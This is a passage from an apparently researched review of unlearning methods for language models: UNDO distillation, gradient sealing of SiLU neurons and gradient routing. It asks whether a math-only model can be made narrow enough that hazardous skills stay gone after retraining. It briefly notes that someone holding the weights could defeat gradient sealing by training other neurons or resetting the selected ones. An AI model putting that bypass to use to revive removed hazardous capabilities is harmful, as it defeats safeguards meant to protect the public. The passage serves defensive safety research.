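With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a small amount of noise. The damaged copy is then trained to imitate the edited model. A larger α makes the lost skill harder to restore, but the repair requires more computation. For arithmetic, the benefit was substantial only when α was about 0.55 or higher. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to retraining as a model trained without the unwanted data, and used 60 to 80% as much computation. It also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired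 this model on too little text.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a way to make it harder to retrain an unwanted skill without needing a new model. In many current models, a neuron's incoming total passes through a curve called SiLU, which is almost flat for very negative totals. Its slope is 0.5 at zero and about −0.0004 at −10. The gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is proportional to this slope, so those weights hardly change when the total is very negative. The method selects neurons that the model would use to learn the unwanted skill and trains the model to keep their totals below a threshold. This may slow ordinary fine-tuning, but someone who has the weights could train other neurons or reset the selected ones.

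### Testing a math-only model by retraining it

Extracting a math-only model could leave other skills in it in the same way. Dong and colleagues did not retrain the mathematics version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, so the abilities it seemed to have lost may return with little training. In the test of RMU on Qwen3.5, training on ordinary data restored most of the hazardous knowledge, so a developer who trains a math-only model further might revive other skills by accident.

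A test of whether an extracted model is narrow therefore has to include retraining. It should check whether the model learns a missing skill faster than a model of the same size and mathematical ability that never had that skill. This comparison is needed because any capable model can learn biology from enough biology text, and even the Wikipedia model with the strictest filter caught up in 350 steps. The test should cover several learning rates and report the fastest recovery, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments. It should also include prompts that supply the missing information, since Shilov and colleagues expect a model without biology to still be able to use biology that a user provides.

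Distillation offers a way to pass this test without finding the parts that do mathematics. Lee and colleagues never located addition in the teacher model, but their student model still learned it without learning most of the multiplication. To build a prover, an engineer could train a new model only on a general model's mathematical output. It is unknown whether such narrow training can produce a strong prover. Lee and colleagues' students were also trained on plenty of ordinary English, and their mathematics went no further than adding and subtracting numbers up to 50.

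### Which part mathematics would have to go in

To remove a subject from a language model, researchers using gradient routing or its successors put that subject in the dedicated part. Cloud and colleagues also used routing to steer a language model towards writing about California. In a small network that moves around a grid, they trained separate parts for a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, then used only the part for the wanted behaviour. None of these experiments used a part dedicated to mathematics. Apart from REX, the methods have worked only in models with at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the models were far smaller.

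Routing mathematics to the dedicated part and keeping only that part would probably not produce a working math-only model. In selective gradient masking, the dedicated part always runs with the rest of the model, so it never learns to work alone. The rest of the model does learn this, because it regularly runs without the dedicated part. An engineer would instead have to train the rest of the model on mathematics, route all other text to the dedicated part, and then delete that part.

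None of these studies has tried this, and it would be a much larger job than removing biology. The removable part would have to absorb most of what a general model learns, compared with 3.7% of the text in the Wikipedia experiment. The main network would also need enough ordinary language to read problems and write solutions, and that language could make many of the missing skills easier to relearn.
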